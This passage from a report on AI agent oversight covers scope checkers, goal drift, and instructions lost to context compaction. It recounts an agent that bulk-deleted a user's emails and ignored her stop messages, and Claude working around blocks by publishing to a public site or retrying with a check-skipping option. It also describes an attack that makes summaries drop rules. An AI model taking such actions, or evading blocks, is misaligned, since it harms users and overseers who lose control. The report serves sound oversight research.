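| Checker | Out-of-scope actions missed | Missed with a scope statement | Authorised actions blocked | Blocked with a scope statement |
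|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The samples were small, with 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, 84 for Codex and 35 for Qwen Code. These results are compatible with Anthropic's 89%, because a command can be out of scope without looking dangerous. For example, removing duplicates from a folder the owner never mentioned looks like an ordinary deletion.

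Clearer goal information helped, but more capable checkers did not. With stronger models from the same companies, Codex and Qwen Code missed as many actions as before. Claude Code missed fewer, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict, and Claude Code blocks an action when it gets no verdict. Extra information about the files and other targets reduced false alarms but not misses.

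### Instructions that disappear during a long run

The approval prompts rely on the assumption that the agent is still working from the user's original request. Over long runs it may depart from that request, which researchers call *goal drift*. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measured goal drift over more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents tended to drift more when a task required them to adapt over a long period and other goals competed with the original one. They seemed to drift partly because they continued patterns in the preceding text more as a run went on.

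Newer models resist this pressure better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents managing a fictional hedge fund kept to their goal of maximising profit even when the researchers pressured them to drift. But when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same direction. Recent observations can therefore outweigh the original goal even when nobody planted them.

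An agent can also lose an instruction outright. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when a run's history gets too long, the harness has the model summarize it, then discards the history and continues from the summary. Developers call this *compaction*. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) studied compaction in recent models that had to rebuild existing programs from scratch. The task prompt gave three rules against cheating, such as a ban on using the internet. On average, about one of the three was missing from the first summary and about two by the tenth.

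In records of real sessions between users and coding agents, compaction usually kept descriptions of what to build. It dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone about six times as often as it dropped those descriptions. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by re-reading its files, but a rule may exist only in the conversation. Compacting earlier and more often made no measurable difference to the scores of the two models with the longest memory, so a developer who looked only at scores would miss the lost instructions.

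Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described such a loss in February 2026. Willison (2026) reproduces her account and describes her screenshots. She had connected OpenClaw, an AI agent running on her Mac mini, to her email. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting emails in bulk. It continued while she spent several minutes sending messages telling it to stop, and she had to run to the computer to end it.

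Yue said that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which caused the agent to lose her instruction. This explanation fits the experiments, but it rests on her account. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, describes the agent only as having "reportedly" tried to delete her emails. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored her later messages, which were new. Her stop order went through the same channel as the rest of the conversation and relied on the agent to act on it, whereas a stop button in the harness would end the run regardless of what was in the model's context.

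*The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested whether compaction is dangerous in itself or only when it omits the user's limits. It gave agents the full history, a summary that kept those limits, or a summary that left them out. Loss of control occurred in 87% of the runs where the summary omitted the limits and in none of the others. The experiment concentrated on four "high-yield" domains, so the rate in everyday use is probably lower.

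The obvious fix is for the harness to store the user's restrictions separately and insert them unchanged after every summary. This would remind the agent of them without asking anyone. It would also protect against an attack that *Governance Decay* (2026) describes, in which an attacker gets the summary to omit a legitimate rule. Prompt-injection defences that look for false instructions can miss this attack because it only has to remove a legitimate one.

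### Restrictions as obstacles

An agent that remembers a restriction may still work around it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described cases in which Claude got past limits on websites and on its own tools. The company judged that the effect on the outside world was minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude can't complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

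Replanning encourages agents to work around restrictions. A good agent treats a failed command as information about the world and looks for another way, but a restriction often appears as a failed command too. Suppose the owner of a shared drive has locked the finance folder. When the agent tries to delete a duplicate there, it gets a "permission denied" error, the same one it would get if someone had set the permissions by mistake. If the agent gets plenty of feedback about the state of the system but none about its goal, it may then look for a password that opens the folder. Each new plan brings it closer to finishing the task by going further beyond what the owner allowed, so better replanning makes the agent harder to stop.

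Anthropic has recorded similar cases. In one, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and auto mode blocked the attempt. In another, after a safety check failed, an agent tried again with an option that skips the check.

When auto mode refuses an action, Claude receives the refusal with instructions to look for another route but not to evade the block. Claude has to judge whether a new route is safer or just an evasion. The limits of three and 20 refusals therefore matter, because they eventually bring in a person. A designer could also mark refusals that express somebody's wishes, so that the agent can distinguish them from technical faults, and require the agent to ask before trying anything else.

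### Which actions deserve a question

In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents using Claude through Anthropic's public API, only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Claude classified the actions from limited context, so the figure is rough. An agent that asked permission only for irreversible actions would ask about eight times per thousand actions.

The testers' catch rates give a rough idea of when prompting a fallible user saves time. Suppose 1% of the shared-drive agent's permanent deletions are mistakes, each mistake loses five hours of work, and answering a prompt takes 20 seconds. A user who catches 17% of mistakes saves an average of 31 seconds per prompt, slightly more than the time spent answering. After 50 prompts, when the same user catches only 5%, the saving falls to nine seconds, so the prompt wastes time. If the agent moves files to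 a trash folder instead and a mistake takes one minute to undo, a prompt saves at most about a tenth of a second.

This supports using fewer permission prompts and making them more informative. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action, which the command alone doesn't reveal. The high rejection rate for plans suggests that a review before the work starts is also worthwhile, though it can't cover what changes later.

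Anthropic argues that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, because such rules would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company benefits from fewer interruptions, but independent evidence on fatigue supports the same conclusion. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. For the shared drive, the owner could let the agent move duplicates to the trash without asking, but have it stop before emptying the trash and show the original request, the affected folders and any file that somebody has changed since the scan.
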